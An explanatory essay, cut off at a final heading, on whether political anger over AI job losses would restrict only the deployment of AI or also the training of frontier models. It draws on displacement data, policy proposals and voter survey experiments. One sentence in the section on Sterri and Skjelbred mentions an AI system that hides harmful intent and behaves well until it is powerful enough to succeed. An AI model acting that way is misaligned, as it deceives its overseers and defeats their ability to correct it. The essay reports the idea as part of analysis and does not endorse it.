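# Why job-protection politics may leave frontier AI training untouched

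## Training, deployment and where job losses occur

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few developers make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Far more organisations use them, including banks, hospitals, law firms and call centres. When someone loses a job to AI, one of these users has usually made the decision, often long after the developer finished the model and sometimes in another country. A government that wants to protect jobs can act at several points between a model's development and its use, and a rule at one point may have little effect at another. The deployment argument holds that job-protection politics affects the use of AI but not the making of frontier models, and it is based on this separation between developers and users.

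Compute is the chips, power and buildings that provide processing capacity for AI. Developers use it for training, which produces a model or raises its abilities, and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer a request or do a task. Deployment means making a model available for real work, whether to customers or inside a firm. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models, often before the public can have them. Displacement covers lost jobs, lost hours and hiring that never happens because AI does work that people did.

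### From the chip to the lost job

A model that will answer customers' questions for a phone company begins with chips. Firms such as Nvidia design them, contract factories make them, and a developer or a cloud company buys them in very large numbers and installs them in a data center. The buyer decides how much to spend, a local authority decides whether the data center may be built, and a utility decides when it gets power. According to *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, this stage matters to people who expect heavy job losses because better chips and bigger data centers provide more compute for training and running AI, which allows stronger models.

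The developer then trains the model, starting with a run in which the chips process an enormous body of text. The software repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. During reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and further adjustments make attempts like the well-graded ones more likely. The developer's managers decide how large the run is and when it stops, and nobody at the phone company has a say. The run isn't specific to customer service either. The same parameters that let the model explain a bill also let it write software or check a contract, so intervening in training is an awkward way to protect any single occupation.

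Testing overlaps with training and continues after it. The developer measures what the model can do and looks for dangerous behaviour, sometimes with outside evaluators. Some tests measure how well a model does work that people are paid for. For GDPval, OpenAI assembled 1,320 tasks from forty-four occupations, which took professionals seven hours on average. Tawil reports that on 220 of these tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model, as equal to or better than the human work 83 percent of the time. In the same month, the best system on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects that take a person several days, completed 4.17 percent of them to a human standard. Both results are for models from last spring, but the contrast still suggests that customer service is more exposed than work made up of long projects, because most enquiries are short and a company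 has often already written down the correct answer.

A developer may already be using its model internally, which requires neither a release nor a customer. Internal deployment is the one case where the company that trains the model is also the employer that adopts it. According to Tawil, top engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic claim that they have almost entirely automated their coding.

The developer also controls the model's release, including who gets access, at what price, and which uses the contract forbids. The phone company may never deal with the developer, and may instead buy a help-desk product from a software vendor that has connected the model to it.

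At the adoption stage, the employer makes the decisions. The phone company chooses which enquiries the software may answer alone, what it may change in a customer's account and when a person has to take over. Each enquiry goes to a data center, where the model runs inference and returns an answer. Economists at Anthropic conducted interviews at 58 of the company's US client firms. *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), Qubit's Hungarian account of the results, reports that nine of the firms had cut outside contractors, including customer-service staff. Such tasks are comparatively easy to specify and hand over, and the economists reason that if a firm could send them to a contractor abroad, it can also send them to an AI. Even so, automation ordered by management often stalls, because a working system needs the help of people who know the job, and they have little wish to build their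 own replacement.

The job itself comes last. Suppose the phone company has 200 agents and the software now handles a third of the enquiries. The company can dismiss people, end its contract with an outside call center, leave posts empty when agents quit, or move agents to complaints that the software handles badly. In the Anthropic interviews, only two firms had abolished a role and dismissed someone because of automation. Two-thirds said they hired fewer people than they would have without AI. The sample is neither random nor representative, and every firm in it was a paying customer of Anthropic's. Because nobody is dismissed when a post stays empty, this form of displacement is hard to see and hard to regulate.

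Some job losses do not follow most of this path. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) reported that some technology firms are cutting labor costs to free capital for AI. These losses result from what the firms spend on AI, regardless of what AI does for them, so a rule on how employers use AI would not cover them.

### What a government could do at each stage

The table lists possible instruments, whether or not any government has adopted them.

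| Instrument | Stage | Party bound |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rules, such as export controls | Chips | Chip makers, sellers and buyers |
| Construction rules, including data center moratoriums | Data center | Builders and operators of data centers |
| Training limit | Training | Developers, and firms that rent compute to them |
| Licensing | Before training or before release | Developers |
| Release review | Testing and release | Developers |
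| Use restriction | Adoption | Employers and professions |
| Taxes | Any stage, depending on the tax base | Chip buyers, developers or employers |
| Compensation | After the loss | Public agencies and whoever funds them |

A data center moratorium is a temporary legal halt to building, expanding or approving data centers. A training limit caps, pauses or requires permission for training runs or the compute they use. Licensing requires a developer to get official permission before training or releasing a model, so it can overlap with a training limit. In a release review, officials or approved evaluators examine a finished model before customers get it. A use restriction governs how employers or professions may apply AI. For the phone company, it might require a person to decide whether to cut off a customer's line.

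Which stage a tax affects depends on what is taxed. A levy on chips or electricity raises the cost of both training and inference, while a levy on automated jobs falls on the company that automates them, such as a phone company.

Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* lists expanded unemployment insurance, large-scale retraining and universal basic income among the proposals for compensating people who lose work. Tawil recommends pilots of wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job. None of these measures stops an employer from adopting AI or a developer from training it. Transformer prefers compensation for now, arguing that restrictions on use would give up much of AI's benefit and could leave workers in a restrictive country competing with automated systems elsewhere.

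### Shared chips, few developers, many employers

The table does not show that the same chips can serve both training and inference, which matters for chip rules and construction rules. Both mostly involve multiplying large grids of numbers. In inference, the chips pass a request through the model's parameters and produce an answer piece by piece. In training, they also work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes more memory and very fast links between the many chips that share the job. Inference splits more easily into separate small jobs.

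Some chips and sites are better suited to training and others to inference, but an operator can often switch a cluster between the two. Reinforcement learning uses both, since the model has to produce attempts by inference before the software can adjust it. A halt to data center construction would therefore limit the compute available for both the phone company's help desk and the developer's next training run, in proportions that depend on how developers divide their compute.

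A training limit has to bind only a handful of developers, while a use restriction has to reach every employer that might adopt AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites a US Census Bureau survey in which about 18 percent of businesses reported using AI in some business function in November 2025. On an older, narrower question about using AI to produce goods and services, the share rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent by late 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 percent of firms actively used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The two surveys reach different firms and ask different questions, so neither gives a definitive adoption rate. Use can also be light. The executives who used AI themselves averaged an hour and a half a week.

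### How much displacement researchers can measure

In late 2026, measured job displacement is small across whole economies. It is more visible in reduced hiring, especially of young people in occupations whose tasks AI can do, but researchers disagree about how much of the reduction AI has caused.

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month through the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Reduced hiring accounts for most of the gap. Experienced workers have no comparable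 gap, and the economists found no economy-wide displacement. They call their results descriptive rather than causal, with good reason, because the gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys.

Danish official records link firms' use of AI to their monthly payrolls, so researchers can study adoption directly. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) compared employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 with each firm's earlier trend. By late 2025, adopters had fallen 11 percent further behind their trend than non-adopters had. The whole gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs, at adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff. These firms employ too few people to noticeably change national employment.

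Vacancies have weakened too. According to IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026), the credit insurer Coface and a French jobs observatory found that each additional 10 percentage points of exposure to AI went with 12.4 percent lower growth in French job vacancies since ChatGPT's launch, relative to less exposed occupations in the same sector. Vacancies for posts requiring years of experience weakened as much as those for junior posts. This need not contradict the American result, because a shortage of vacancies affects experienced workers only when they change jobs, and they may stay employed throughout. Coface does not claim to have isolated AI's contribution either.

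Canadian data point the other way. Statistics Canada's economists compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026 (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*). The hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in jobs more vulnerable to it. If AI were the main cause, one would expect a larger fall in the more vulnerable jobs. The Yale Budget Lab's October analysis also found no clear employment signal (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026). Kharazian (2026), in *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, reports that among more than 21,000 US firms, heavy adopters increased headcount by about 10 percent over two years. However, the data come from Ramp, Kharazian's employer, and the adopters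 were already growing faster than other firms, so the difference is hard to attribute to AI.

Most employers report that AI has had no effect on staffing. In the Census Bureau's survey for the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 percent said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, 2.3 percent said it had raised it and 2.0 percent said it had lowered it. OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, a survey brief of December 2026 covering 14 countries, found no widespread displacement. Eleven percent of employers that use AI had cut staff in the past year, and Sostav's *ИИ пока не приводит к массовым увольнениям* puts the share at 12 percent among employers that do not use it. Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*, a Serbian report on the survey, adds that only 9 percent of the AI-using employers that cut staff said AI played a major role in the decision. That is about 1 percent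 of all employers that use AI.

Counts of announced layoffs look more dramatic. US employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November 2026, 41 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) for the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers gave AI as the reason for 142,393 of them, about 21 percent, according to the firm's figures in the German market report *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026). These figures cover announced cuts and rely on employers' own explanations, and an employer may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. Goldman Sachs, using its own count, attributed 208,000 US corporate job cuts to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, with just 1,200 in October. People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026) names customer service, marketing and graphic design among the occupations where the bank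 sees weakness. US unemployment in October was 4.1 percent, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

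## The argument that job politics stops at deployment, and the opposite claim

Measured displacement is still small, so nobody has yet seen how a democracy responds when AI takes jobs on a large scale. The deployment argument is a forecast of that response. It depends on five premises, all at least partly empirical.

1. Harm appears at adoption, when an employer puts AI to work. This would be false if most losses came from elsewhere, for example from firms that cut staff to pay for AI investment, as some technology firms already do.
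2. Blame and demands settle at the same point. An agent who loses work to a help-desk program blames the phone company and asks for a rule on phone companies. Evidence that people who worry mainly about jobs ask for limits on developers as readily as for limits on employers would refute this.
3. Ready-made remedies exist there. Legislators and unions have long experience with staffing rules, retraining and unemployment benefits. The premise fails if these instruments prove unusable against AI, and it loses much of its force if politicians have equally familiar ways to stop a data center.
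4. The remedies absorb the demand. Once workers have protection or compensation, too little anger remains to carry a training limit through a legislature. A country that passed strong protections and then saw support for training limits keep growing would be a counterexample.
5. The remedies do not bind training. A rule that a person must approve each disconnection places a duty on the phone company and none on the developer. That much follows from the wording of the rule. Whether developers train less when such rules cost them sales is a factual question, and a clear fall in training budgets would count against the premise.

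The argument depends mostly on the claim that remedies satisfy workers' demand for protection, because workers who begin by asking for restrictions on use could otherwise go on to ask for more. This claim is also the hardest to test. If a country adopts wage insurance and nobody there campaigns against training, the insurance may have satisfied people, or they may never have cared about training.

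### Remedies that politicians have ready

In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, an essay from around February 2025, Anton Leicht argues that job losses could dominate AI policy. Voters notice when people close to them lose work and vote accordingly, and the major parties have long experience in promising jobs. Politicians could therefore reuse existing policies. Leicht's examples, all of which apply to employers, are negotiated job guarantees, oversight requirements that slow adoption, and outright bans on using the technology for tasks it could automate.

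In the same essay, however, he foresees politicians withdrawing the support that helps AI advance quickly, such as easy permits, new energy supply, public-private partnerships and help with investment. He thinks parties might do this even before widespread job losses appear. This complicates the deployment argument because training depends on those permits and that power, so an easy political response to job losses may also affect training.

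By mid-2025 Leicht had become more doubtful about the remedies themselves. In *AI & Jobs: Politics without Policy*, he looks for a proposal that a mainstream politician would feel good about introducing as a draft bill tomorrow, and finds none. A universal basic income would replace wages, but people would lose the leverage that comes from being needed at work, and a government could later stop paying. A majority of Americans opposed the idea in 2020. Rules that require human sign-off look like red tape and slow an economy that competes with others. Barriers to adoption would delay firms until they found workarounds, but the unions likely to want them represent jobs less exposed to AI and have limited influence in their parties.

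He expects politicians to adapt old platforms instead. They might copy the limits on automation at US ports, promise tariffs to create AI-resistant jobs, or try to break the ties between AI developers and the largest technology companies.

Leicht's two positions are compatible if a remedy can be easy to propose and still fail to protect jobs. Such a remedy might satisfy the demand for job protection for only one election. Workers who won a human-approval rule and lost their jobs anyway would have reason to ask for something stronger. One of the recycled platforms would also affect the developers directly, since large technology companies supply several developers with money and compute.

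### Three conclusions of different strength

People who accept the premises can draw conclusions that differ a good deal in strength, and evidence for one may do nothing for another.

The weakest version of the argument is that training limits do not follow automatically from anger over jobs. Someone has to make a separate case for them, write the bill and persuade a movement to adopt it. A labour movement could still do this later, so a single successful campaign would not refute this version.

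A stronger claim is that job politics draws effort away from training limits. Leicht expects labor issues to take headlines, press questions and legislative initiatives that other AI concerns would otherwise get. His example is the press conference for Stargate, a $500 billion investment in compute by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. Executives there promised enormous changes to science and productivity, and reporters repeatedly asked about jobs. One press conference is weak evidence. Attention to AI can also grow, and a voter who becomes interested because of a layoff may go on to hear about other dangers. Leicht later called job disruption one of the few starting points for effective AI policy, because mainstream politicians already understand it.

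The strongest claim is that use restrictions make frontier AI more dangerous. In *Automation and its Discontents*, published in *Philosophy of AI*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) give the reasoning for the extreme case, a ban on deployment. They expect such a ban to have weak popular support and to leave research running. Investors could keep funding research while they looked for ways around the ban or tried to turn public opinion against it. As the unused models became more capable, the temptation to use them would grow. When the ban ended, society would receive all the accumulated capability at once. Sterri and Skjelbred think this might be riskier than gradual deployment, in which people test each model in the real world before the next arrives. They also expect unemployment to rise much more sharply than it would under gradual deployment.

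The phone company with 200 agents illustrates the effect on employment. Suppose each year's new models can do the work of 20 more agents, and 30 agents quit every year. If the company adopts each model as it appears, it leaves 20 posts unfilled each year and dismisses nobody. If a ban holds for four years and then ends, 80 posts become redundant at once. Only 30 agents quit that year, so the company dismisses 50. In practice, connecting the software to the company's systems would take time, which would spread the dismissals out.

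Models accumulate this way only under fairly unusual conditions. The ban has to be broad, because if it covers only a few professions, developers can still sell to everyone else and continue real-world testing there. Investors must also expect the ban to end, since they have little reason to fund more research if it seems permanent. Sterri and Skjelbred say elsewhere in the paper that funding disappears without the prospect of profit. They offer no historical case of a technology that accumulated behind a ban and then spread suddenly. Their reasoning is therefore a poor objection to an ordinary use restriction, such as requiring a human decision in one industry.

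A ban on outside deployment might also not cover internal deployment. Developers could then keep using their best models to write software and do research, while the rest of society had little experience of what those models could do. Much of the danger would remain even without a sudden release to employers.

### Mass unemployment as a route to a research ban

Sterri and Skjelbred think job politics could still limit training, because sufficiently rapid job loss could produce an international ban on frontier AI research. They think safety advocates should plan for that possibility. By "ban" they also mean a temporary halt that gives researchers time to make AI safe.

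Their proposal responds to an argument by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne. The three suggest that ordinary safety work may backfire by preventing the accidents that would frighten people into banning dangerous research, and that advocates might do better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that this is permissible or that it would work. Companies can present a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a very large one may come too late. An AI system that meant harm might also behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed, so there might be no warning.

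Job losses would be harder to explain away and would affect far more people. In Sterri and Skjelbred's scenario, AI first replaces workers quickly in many sectors. Displaced workers need time to search for work or retrain, and some may not try because they expect AI to take the next job before they have learned it. Anger spreads, as it did among the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. Unions and economic justice groups organise this anger, and employers' organisations and small businesses may join if rapid displacement threatens them financially. Labour movements then coordinate across borders and demand that governments sign and enforce a global ban, with support from workers in countries where jobs have not yet been lost. The workers want to freeze AI before it endangers more jobs, and the freeze would incidentally protect humanity from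 the more powerful systems that would have followed.

This sequence depends on rapid displacement. If displacement is gradual, new sectors can absorb some of the workers, and elites can manage dissent with small concessions. Workers may also see losing a job as a personal failure to learn new skills, which gives them little reason to organise.

Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, in the short run, advocates of a research ban might oppose policies that slow automation or soften its effects, including worker protections, taxes on firms' use of AI, and cash support such as a basic income. These are close to the remedies in the deployment argument. Both sides agree that such remedies can reduce anger and that restricting deployment would probably not stop research. They disagree about what happens when job losses arrive faster than governments can respond, and no one has data on that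 case.

The two authors call such strategies "at the very least, ethically dubious". Advocates would be allowing, or even accelerating, serious harm to workers to prevent a catastrophe that may never come. Mass unemployment could also make catastrophe more likely. Skilled people without work might turn to violence and misuse AI. An authoritarian backlash could wreck the international cooperation that a ban requires, and unstable countries might be more prone to nuclear war or engineered pandemics.

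In defence, Sterri and Skjelbred point out that societies generally let firms replace workers with machines, provided the workers get due notice, because automation has made almost everyone richer in the long run. They consider replacing workers morally better than letting accidents happen. But automation is usually justified by its eventual benefits to people, and the purpose here is to provoke enough suffering to stop the technology. A worker could reasonably accept being replaced for the first reason but not for the second.

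The strategy also has a credibility problem, which the paper acknowledges. Workers would have little reason to trust safety advocates who had done nothing to prevent automation, and even less reason to trust those who had encouraged it. Sterri and Skjelbred imagine a division of labour in which some advocates speed up automation while others build alliances with unions. This arrangement would probably fail if the public learned of it, and the plan has already been published in an academic journal.

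### From worker anger to a ban on research

The evidence on displacement so far resembles Sterri and Skjelbred's unfavourable case. In the American payroll data, reduced hiring accounts for most of the gap among young workers. Applicants who get no reply rarely know whether the cause was AI, a weak economy or a poor application, and applicants to different firms share no workplace where they could organise. Sterri and Skjelbred allow that well-founded expectations of job loss could mobilise people before the losses come, so the small displacement measured so far makes their mobilisation scenario less likely for now but does not rule it out.

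A research ban also does little for someone who has already lost a job. By the time unemployment is high enough to create a mass movement, the models that caused it exist, and employers can run them without further training. The ban protects people whose work only a future model could do, while people whose work existing models can do need a use restriction, compensation or another job. A union with members in both groups would have good reason to ask for help with current losses first, and by Sterri and Skjelbred's own account, that help would weaken support for the ban.

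The movement would have to succeed before AI had weakened it. People lose political leverage when the labor market no longer needs them, as Leicht notes in his criticism of basic income. Strikes work by stopping work, so they are less effective when software can do it. In an international campaign, call center workers in a country with no frontier developer can press their own government to sign a treaty, but they have no direct hold over a training run abroad.

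In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who both have strong support among the American left, did propose a research ban. Their bill would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until new federal safety rules existed. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue the rules, and it would have Cabinet rank, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

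In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's central definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. This could matter a great deal to workers, since software that could replace most office workers might well qualify. But the sponsors led with the danger of losing control of AI. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said the bill aimed to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a Google DeepMind engineer who called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

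A March draft of Sanders's data center bill (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) had already used similar material, citing an open letter that asked AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. These bills show that politicians who appeal to workers can also support training limits. They are weak evidence that anger over jobs leads to such support by itself, since the sponsors drew on a separate argument about safety and control. The superintelligence bill was also unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

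### Backlash on the right and the doubts of safety advocates

Some conservatives have looked for common ground with unions too. Remmelt's forum post *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI* (2025) excerpted The Verge's report on that year's National Conservatism conference. Michael Toscano, who directs a technology initiative for families, told the audience that unions have long experience of confronting technological change and deserve a hearing. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, accused the AI industry of wanting mass unemployment and planning "UBI-based communism". Someone with Miller's view sees income support as part of the harm, so paying it would not ease their anger.

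In a May 2023 essay on why public anger might delay human-level AI, Miller described how unemployment could lead to slower AI training. Unemployed lawyers, accountants and engineers would have the education, time and savings to organise a movement, and they would worry about their children's careers. They might come to see AI itself as evil. Researchers would then leave a stigmatised profession, investors would sell, and suppliers of chips and cloud computing would refuse to deal with AI companies. New laws could follow, but the stigma might slow training without them. Miller expected unemployment to provoke such a backlash within about 5 to 20 years.

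The opposite claim challenges the premise that blame settles on the employer. It also requires moral disapproval to extend to AI as a whole, which is difficult because AI is a very broad category and people may resent a layoff while they keep using AI themselves. One reader of the essay replied that outrage would be misdirected, since it would probably start with the misuse of narrower systems that pose little of the extreme danger. The essay lists sexual uses and violence as further triggers, and public anger about those could easily lead to bans on particular products.

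The conference excerpts started a similar dispute among people concerned with AI safety. One participant in the online discussion thought the conservatives mostly wanted to keep AI from being adopted in particular settings, without directly limiting its development, and judged this neutral or harmful for safety. Another was content to work with anyone who wanted to stop the development of human-level AI, whatever their reasons. Neither offered much evidence about what the conservatives would support. Miller (2025), in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference*, says the excerpts attracted little interest on the Effective Altruism Forum and a fair amount of controversy on LessWrong, two sites where people discuss AI risk.

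Party incentives complicate any such alliance. In *AI & Jobs: Enter Populism?*, written after the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, Leicht calls it a mistake to count on job losses to produce support for strong AI regulation. Democrats have more reason to campaign against AI, because the young, urban office workers most exposed to it tend to vote for them. Republicans, as the governing party, have tied themselves to AI companies and would struggle to campaign against a boom they promoted. They can instead tell voters that the country will lose some office jobs and gain blue-collar work building data centers. A party that wins on that message has a reason to approve more compute, which would make training easier.

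Safety advocates then have to decide whom to join, and Leicht sees a risk in each choice. They could ally with workers and firms that AI threatens, as some did when they sought support from a performers' union for California's SB 1047, but this would make it harder to persuade politicians who favour rapid technological progress. An alliance with the technology industry would suit the many advocates who think advanced AI could bring enormous benefits, but it would expose them to the backlash against the industry. Staying neutral would avoid both problems but leave them without a political champion.

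Leicht expects different organisations to choose differently, whereas Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that they idealise the safety community as something close to a single coordinated agent. The difference matters because a few groups that take sides can make the neutral ones look partisan. Leicht also doubts that quiet agreement among experts could deliver a slowdown in development, because a slowdown would be so politically difficult.

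## What voters ask for when AI threatens jobs

Newsday cites a poll in which 40 percent of Americans feared losing their job to technology, up from 28 percent two years earlier. Safety advocates who seek allies among angry workers have to guess what those workers would support, and the deployment argument also depends on a guess about their demands.

The clearest evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign respondents to read different texts and then compare their answers. Without random assignment, it is hard to tell whether fear of AI changes what people want, because people who fear AI may also differ from others in age, education and politics.

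### A politician's warning about jobs

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in October and early November 2024: 3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy. They preregistered the study, filing their plan before collecting the data. A control group of about 3,300 read nothing. Everyone else read one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician and had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages, and promised to protect workers from automation and AI. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the balanced speech, the politician called the future uncertain and promised some of each.

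In the control group, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced speech by 4.0, while the optimistic speech lowered it by 2.6. People who read the pessimistic speech were also 12.1 points more likely to give job losses as a reason.

It had much less effect on which action they wanted. Respondents could choose any number of nine policies. One promoted technology through tax credits and subsidies for innovation. Three restrained it or the companies behind it: a tax on firms that use robots, the break-up of big technology companies, and stronger regulation of AI and social media. The other five would help workers through education and training, a minimum wage, a universal income, lower taxes on labor or better unemployment benefits. All three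 speeches raised support for regulation, redistribution and education slightly and by similar amounts. The optimistic speech had this effect too, so fear of job loss is a poor explanation for it.

Support for the robot tax, by contrast, was clearly higher after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one. Compared with reading nothing, the pessimistic speech raised support by about 3.5 points in the United States and Italy, a borderline statistically significant result, and had no detectable effect in Germany. Fear of job loss therefore had its most distinct effect on support for a policy that acts on adoption. This fits the deployment argument, but the effect is small.

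The researchers also tested whether people would act on their views. They posted three petitions on Change.org, one for each speech, and asked respondents whether they would sign one. In the control group, 45 percent said yes. The optimistic and balanced speeches lowered that share by about 3 points, and the pessimistic speech had no clear effect. But the pessimistic speech made people over 65 about 8 points more likely to choose the pessimistic petition. The researchers examined many subgroups, so this result may be due to chance.

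When the researchers resurveyed 2,991 of the respondents about two months later, the speeches no longer had any measurable effect on policy preferences. A three-paragraph speech is mild compared with losing a job, so these results probably understate the effect of real displacement. A more personal treatment may have more influence. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anelli and three co-authors showed workers a video of a language model performing the main task of their own occupation. The video affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation but not for traditional redistribution.

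### Lost jobs and lower prices

Much of the evidence on North America comes from a single November 2023 survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians. According to *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026), the survey produced articles in three academic journals and another in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. When these articles agree, they do not independently confirm one another, because they all draw on the same people's answers.

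*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, used the survey for a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a scenario at random to measure how much each affects people's answers. The Foreign Affairs article *The Coming AI Backlash* (2025), reproduced by Vandenbroeck under the same title, describes the 81 scenarios, in which either AI or offshoring (moving work to other countries) affected employment and prices. In one, AI halved the price of smartphones, eliminated a quarter of factory jobs and created 25 percent more data science jobs. In another, customer service jobs fell by a quarter and prices stayed the same. Each respondent judged four scenarios, all about AI or all about offshoring.

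Respondents reacted at least as strongly to changes in prices as in employment. They also preferred AI to offshoring, especially if they were Democrats. Both results suggest that opposition depends on what the public gets in return for the lost jobs. If a phone company replaces a quarter of its agents with software and lowers everyone's bill, many customers may accept the exchange. They may object if the company keeps the savings. People seem to expect the second outcome, since respondents generally thought AI would raise company profits but not lower prices.

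The team then asked respondents to rate their support for five policies on a scale from one to five. Worker retraining came first, averaging about 4, followed by regulation and higher social spending. Immigration restrictions averaged 3.4 and trade restrictions 3.2. For people who had read about AI, the regulation option applied to AI's deployment, so even this option did not address the training of models.

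### What "delay" meant

Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* that people who see AI as a threat prefer policies that delay job loss to policies that help workers adapt. This seems to be the result most favourable to limits on AI. But the survey defined delay much more broadly than slowing AI down, so people who prefer delay do not necessarily want that.

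The 6,056 respondents (3,025 Americans and 3,031 Canadians) first watched a short video about ChatGPT. They then predicted what would happen if a company adopted generative AI, including whether its profits, prices, product quality, wages and hiring would rise or fall, and whether the software would make workers better at their jobs or replace them. The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people by their patterns of answers, and settled on four groups.

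The largest group, with 37.5 percent of respondents, was the "Substituters", who expected AI to replace workers, lower wages and worsen products while companies profited. The "Complementers", with 33.5 percent, expected AI to improve workers' skills and companies' products, although many also expected less hiring. Another 17 percent mostly answered that they did not know, and 12 percent expected AI to make little difference.

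Respondents could then choose up to three policies from a list of ten. Four of these would help people after a shock: reskilling programs, investment in education and training, higher social spending and a basic income. The other six would try to prevent job losses, and these are the policies that the researchers describe as delay:

- regulating AI
- taxing automation and AI
- subsidising companies exposed to the technology so that they keep jobs
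- reducing low-skilled immigration
- reducing high-skilled immigration
- restricting trade

Half of the delay options have nothing to do with AI. A voter who wanted fewer immigrants counted as favouring delay, even though that policy would affect neither the phone company's software nor the developer's next model. The subsidy would pay employers to keep staff, and the tax would make automation more expensive. Only "regulating AI" could include a training limit, though the label doesn't mention one.

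Substituters were more likely than Complementers to choose taxing AI, regulating it and reducing immigration, especially low-skilled immigration. Complementers were more likely to choose education and reskilling, but also trade restrictions, which doesn't fit a simple division between people who want delay and people who want adaptation. Regulating AI and reskilling workers were the most popular choices in every group, so the groups largely favored the same policies to different degrees.

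Limiting people to three choices strengthens this survey because it forced them to leave out policies they might otherwise have approved. But the researchers measured beliefs about AI rather than assigning them, so something else about Substituters, such as being more often rural and middle-aged than Complementers, may explain their choices. The researchers adjusted for such characteristics when they sorted people into groups, but that does not show that beliefs about AI caused the policy choices.

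Politicians may also respond with policies that voters didn't ask for. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI among Politicians and the Public* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians more often expected AI to complement workers and favoured long-term responses, while the constituents preferred protection against short-term harm. Local politicians have little say over national AI policy, but if national legislators hold similar views, they could respond to demands for protection with worker training programs.

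### Whether compensation would satisfy people

Retraining is popular, and some evidence suggests that it reduces political anger. Vandenbroeck's text cites research by the political economist Yotam Margalit, which found that in the United States under George W. Bush, incumbent parties did better in counties where more of the laid-off workers qualified for retraining. This supports the claim that such remedies reduce demand for stronger measures, at least when job losses are on the scale of that decade's.

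However, work provides more than income. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most workers would leave their job if they received their full salary as a guaranteed income, but a fifth would stay even if that income were 120 percent of their salary. Those who would stay were spread almost evenly across income levels. Only 26 percent of workers valued their job mainly for pay and benefits. The rest valued it mainly for its purpose, social life or recognition.

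Jacobs, who works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, concludes that a basic income may be necessary after a large AI shock but may not make up for everything people lose. His survey does not show what people who turned down a hypothetical offer to quit would do if they actually lost their jobs. Those who missed the work might campaign for a restriction on AI use, look for another job or blame the government. Workers who valued their jobs for more than the money became more pessimistic about politics when they expected AI to harm work in their industry, and more inclined to think the political system was rigged. If this attitude spreads, income support will reduce anger less than is assumed in the deployment argument, though that anger could be directed at almost any target.

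### Blame that moves to immigrants and trade

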